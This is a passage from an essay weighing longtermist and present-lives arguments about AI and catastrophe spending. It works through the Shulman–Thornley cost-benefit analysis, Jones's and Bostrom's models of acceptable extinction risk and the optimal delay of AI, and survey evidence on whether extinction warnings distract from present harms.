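Another worry is that strong longtermism could justify violating serious moral constraints, such as the ban on killing innocent people. For example, if the French Revolution made the world more liberal in the long run, strong longtermism might seem to justify the guillotine. Greaves and MacAskill think it would not, because constraints this serious are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. Their answer depends mostly on the first reason, which fits a little awkwardly with their claim that minor constraints should be overridden as the stakes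 rise. They need a distinction between minor and serious constraints that holds even when billions of expected lives are at stake. Ordinary donations don't raise this problem, since they don't come close to violating a serious constraint.

Another objection is that we can't owe anything to people whose existence depends on our choice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would excuse governments from acting on climate change, because it will mostly harm people not yet born, whose identities depend on the policy, as in the soil example. Their reply shows that we have duties about how well future people live, but not that we have a duty to make sure they exist. Nearly all of the research's billion expected lives depend on that second duty.

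### Dividing a budget between moral views

A donor who is unsure whether possible future people count can divide the money among different moral views. Coefficient Giving has described a version of this approach, which it calls worldview diversification. This means giving each plausible set of moral and empirical views its own substantial budget instead of ranking every grant on a single scale.

The table divides the running example's $1 billion between the two options.

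| Share for research | Lives saved by the charities | Expected present lives saved by research | Expected lives saved by research, restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 286,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 257,000 | 8,200 | 100 million |
| 50% | 143,000 | 41,000 | 500 million |
| 100% | 0 | 82,000 | 1 billion |

Splitting the money is not the best choice on either view. If only present people count, an even split saves 102,000 fewer people than giving everything to the charities. On the restricted estimate, an even split achieves half as much as giving everything to the research. The reason for dividing the money has to be that the donor doesn't want to allocate all of it based on one uncertain view.

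When returns diminish, splitting money between reducing long-run risk and helping people alive today sacrifices less risk reduction. If risk reduction grew with the square root of research spending, half the money would achieve 71% of the reduction. This matters to a funder with $1 billion, who could use up the best projects, but hardly to a donor with $10,000. A small donor who wants philanthropy as a whole to reflect several moral views should look at how others have divided their money and give to whichever side has too little.

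### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley think governments should use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, as they do for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they put the risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

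They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, the benefit to Americans is as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 in 9 people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
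2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a reduction of that size makes the package worth about $8 trillion, 20 times its cost.

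The size of the reduction is again the weak point. They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This helps readers picture the number but gives no evidence for it. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about 5% of the decade's risk. If the package removed only 1%, the share that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI spending, it would be worth about $120 billion on the cautious assumptions and $300 billion at the higher value of life and lower discount rate. Both figures are below a cost of $400 billion.

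AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. If $10 billion bought ten times the running example's risk reduction within the decade, that reduction would be worth about $65 billion even on the cautious assumptions. At the much lower effectiveness in Jones's 2025 spending model, the reduction would be worth only about $800 million. So the package as a whole could pass the test while its AI component failed, or the reverse.

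### Whether the long-run argument asks too much of citizens

Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because it supports extreme sacrifices as well as sensible precautions. In the running example, a government that valued each of the billion expected lives on the restricted estimate at $10 million would pay up to $10 quadrillion, about 90 years of world output, to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against combining a count of future lives with a government's usual price per life in this way.

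Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it accepted the argument. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would remove any government that tried, so they conclude that the argument cannot guide a democracy.

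They propose instead to fund whatever passes the cost-benefit test, plus anything else citizens are willing to pay for out of moral concern. American agencies have already counted such concern in a few cases. The Department of Justice, for instance, considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-run prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

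Longtermists would be free to persuade people to pay more, and there is some evidence that they could. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. However, people who give these answers in a survey may still be unwilling to pay a tax to prevent extinction.

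Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the most effective projects pass the ordinary test anyway and projects often make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, and so would an early-warning system that halves the second. Once either is in place, adding the other reduces the risk by only a quarter of a point.

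This is a good argument that extra spending buys less and less safety, but it doesn't show that the remaining gains are unimportant to a longtermist. On the restricted estimate, reducing the risk by even 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 billion expected lives. The better reason for longtermists to accept the limit is that they have no right to impose the cost on people who disagree.

Toby Ord rejects the charge of overshooting. He argues that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may force citizens to give up, as most people who think foreigners matter equally already do. Many other moral views also treat extinction as especially bad without demanding extreme sacrifice. For example, a person might feel bound not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Ord points out that his proposals are modest. He estimates that the world spends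 less than a thousandth of 1% of its output on existential risk, and suggests raising this at least a hundredfold, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target.

The answer to Ord is that the charge concerns only the argument from the huge number of future lives, and that the other arguments don't establish where a government should stop spending. An official needs to know how much a project must lower the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding, which cost-benefit analysis can estimate but respect for past generations can't. Ord seems right that longtermism need not be extreme, but his 1% is a judgment about what is reasonable, not a result of the long-run calculation. It is also a larger commitment than the package, which costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year.

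### What a year's delay costs

The present-lives and long-run calculations differ most over how fast to develop AI. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI ended all deaths, which is an extreme assumption, each year of delay would result in 62 million deaths, equal to about 0.76% of the people alive today. A year's delay would save more of these people than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than roughly three-quarters of a percentage point.

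The exact figure depends on the baseline risk, because people who die during the delay lose their chance of a very long life only if the AI would have been safe. If *p* is the risk without a delay and *h* is the share of people who die in a year, the delay is worthwhile when

**risk reduction > (1 − p) × h ÷ (1 − h)**

At a baseline risk of 10%, the reduction must be at least 0.69 percentage points, and at 50% it must be at least 0.38. At the running example's 0.1%, a one-year delay could not be worth it, because even eliminating the entire risk would save only 8.2 million people, as many as die in 48 days.

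In the long-run calculation, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would therefore be justified if it reduced that risk by an amount that is at most one billionth, over seven million times smaller than the reduction that people alive today would need.

| What counts | Loss from a year's delay | Risk reduction that makes up for it |
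|---|---|---|
| Present people, if AI would end all deaths | 62 million lives | About 0.76 percentage points |
| Present people, if AI would prevent one death in ten | 6.2 million lives | About 0.076 percentage points |
| Restricted estimate, if AI would end all deaths | 62 million out of 10¹⁴ lives | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| Bostrom's 2003 exchange rate | About a billionth of the future | About 1 in a billion |

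In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for buying "an extra year or two". On the long-run calculation, this is worth doing if it lowers the risk by any noticeable amount. If only people alive today count, whether it is worth doing depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support an extra year if it removes at least 7% of that risk, or two years if they remove at least 14%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support one year only if it removes at least three-quarters of that risk, and could not justify two. These thresholds assume that AI would end all deaths, so they are close to the highest that concern for survival alone could support.

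### How much risk people would accept for a better life

Longer lives are only part of what AI might offer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth as well. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

**value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

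The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. This is less than 10 times, so it makes sense to start. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable to them compared with further consumption, and at some point they should stop.

When society should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the utility of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, society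 should never start.

In his second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live comfortably gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a larger risk because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. Jones assumes that halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk then rises to more than a quarter.

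He finds that if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't make people live longer, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves death rates, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

That second result depends on treating AI as a choice between now and never. If society could adopt the same technology fifty years later at a lower risk, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives. Concern for the future would then favour waiting, as it does in Bostrom's 2003 argument. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and in August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results. With the corrected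 code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and he notes that they might want a stricter limit.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In his 2026 paper on timing, which counts only people already alive, Bostrom estimates that they have 40 years left on average. If AI led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching if

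**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%. The 97% is a break-even point for average life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much risk. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance.

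Those models also include the option of delaying launch while safety improves. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, except when the risk is very high and progress is slow. Launching early tends to be better when safety progress is either very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study that system instead of its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to build a deployable system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it.

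The short delays partly reflect a simplification. Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but implies 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths will come later. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the wait that gives people the best chance of living to see a safe launch is about five months at Bostrom's death rate and nine or ten years at the real one.

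The best date also differs between people, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people with hard lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a government that gives priority to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier launch. Jones's models similarly imply that poor people would accept more risk than rich people in exchange for higher living standards. Neither argument shows that the poor would receive the benefits, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who would gain out of his paper.

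Häggström finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper in support of acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse a purely person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament". His position has changed less than it seems, since *Astronomical Waste* already argued in 2003 that people who care only about present lives should value speed if they might live to benefit from it.

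A pause could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden leap in AI when it ended. Enforcement might require powerful surveillance, and a temporary pause could become permanent. If people who count the whole future would accept a year's delay to cut the risk by 1 in a billion, they should also reject a delay that raises it by 1 in a billion. Whether a pause makes AI safer or more dangerous should therefore matter far more to them than how long it lasts.

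### Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Some critics think the long-run argument already does harm by drawing attention away from what AI does to people now. A writer in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are among the loudest in warning that it could destroy civilisation. One suggested reason is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the damage their products already cause.

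Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks from AI reduce concern about its present problems. In online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines remained just as aware of the present harms. Participants generally worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about the end of the world. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

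The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments count against its simplest version, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But what people report after reading a few headlines may not predict the effect of years of coverage. Critics also worry about legislators, journalists and companies, who have limited time and may use one problem as an excuse to neglect another. A survey of the public can't rule that out. The conflict is unavoidable with money, because a dollar spent on preventing a takeover can't also pay for investigating a biased hiring system.

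Warnings of extinction may not mobilise people very effectively. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on its governance, so they have practical experience but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, a campaigner who accepts the long-run calculation may still do better to talk about harm to people alive today.
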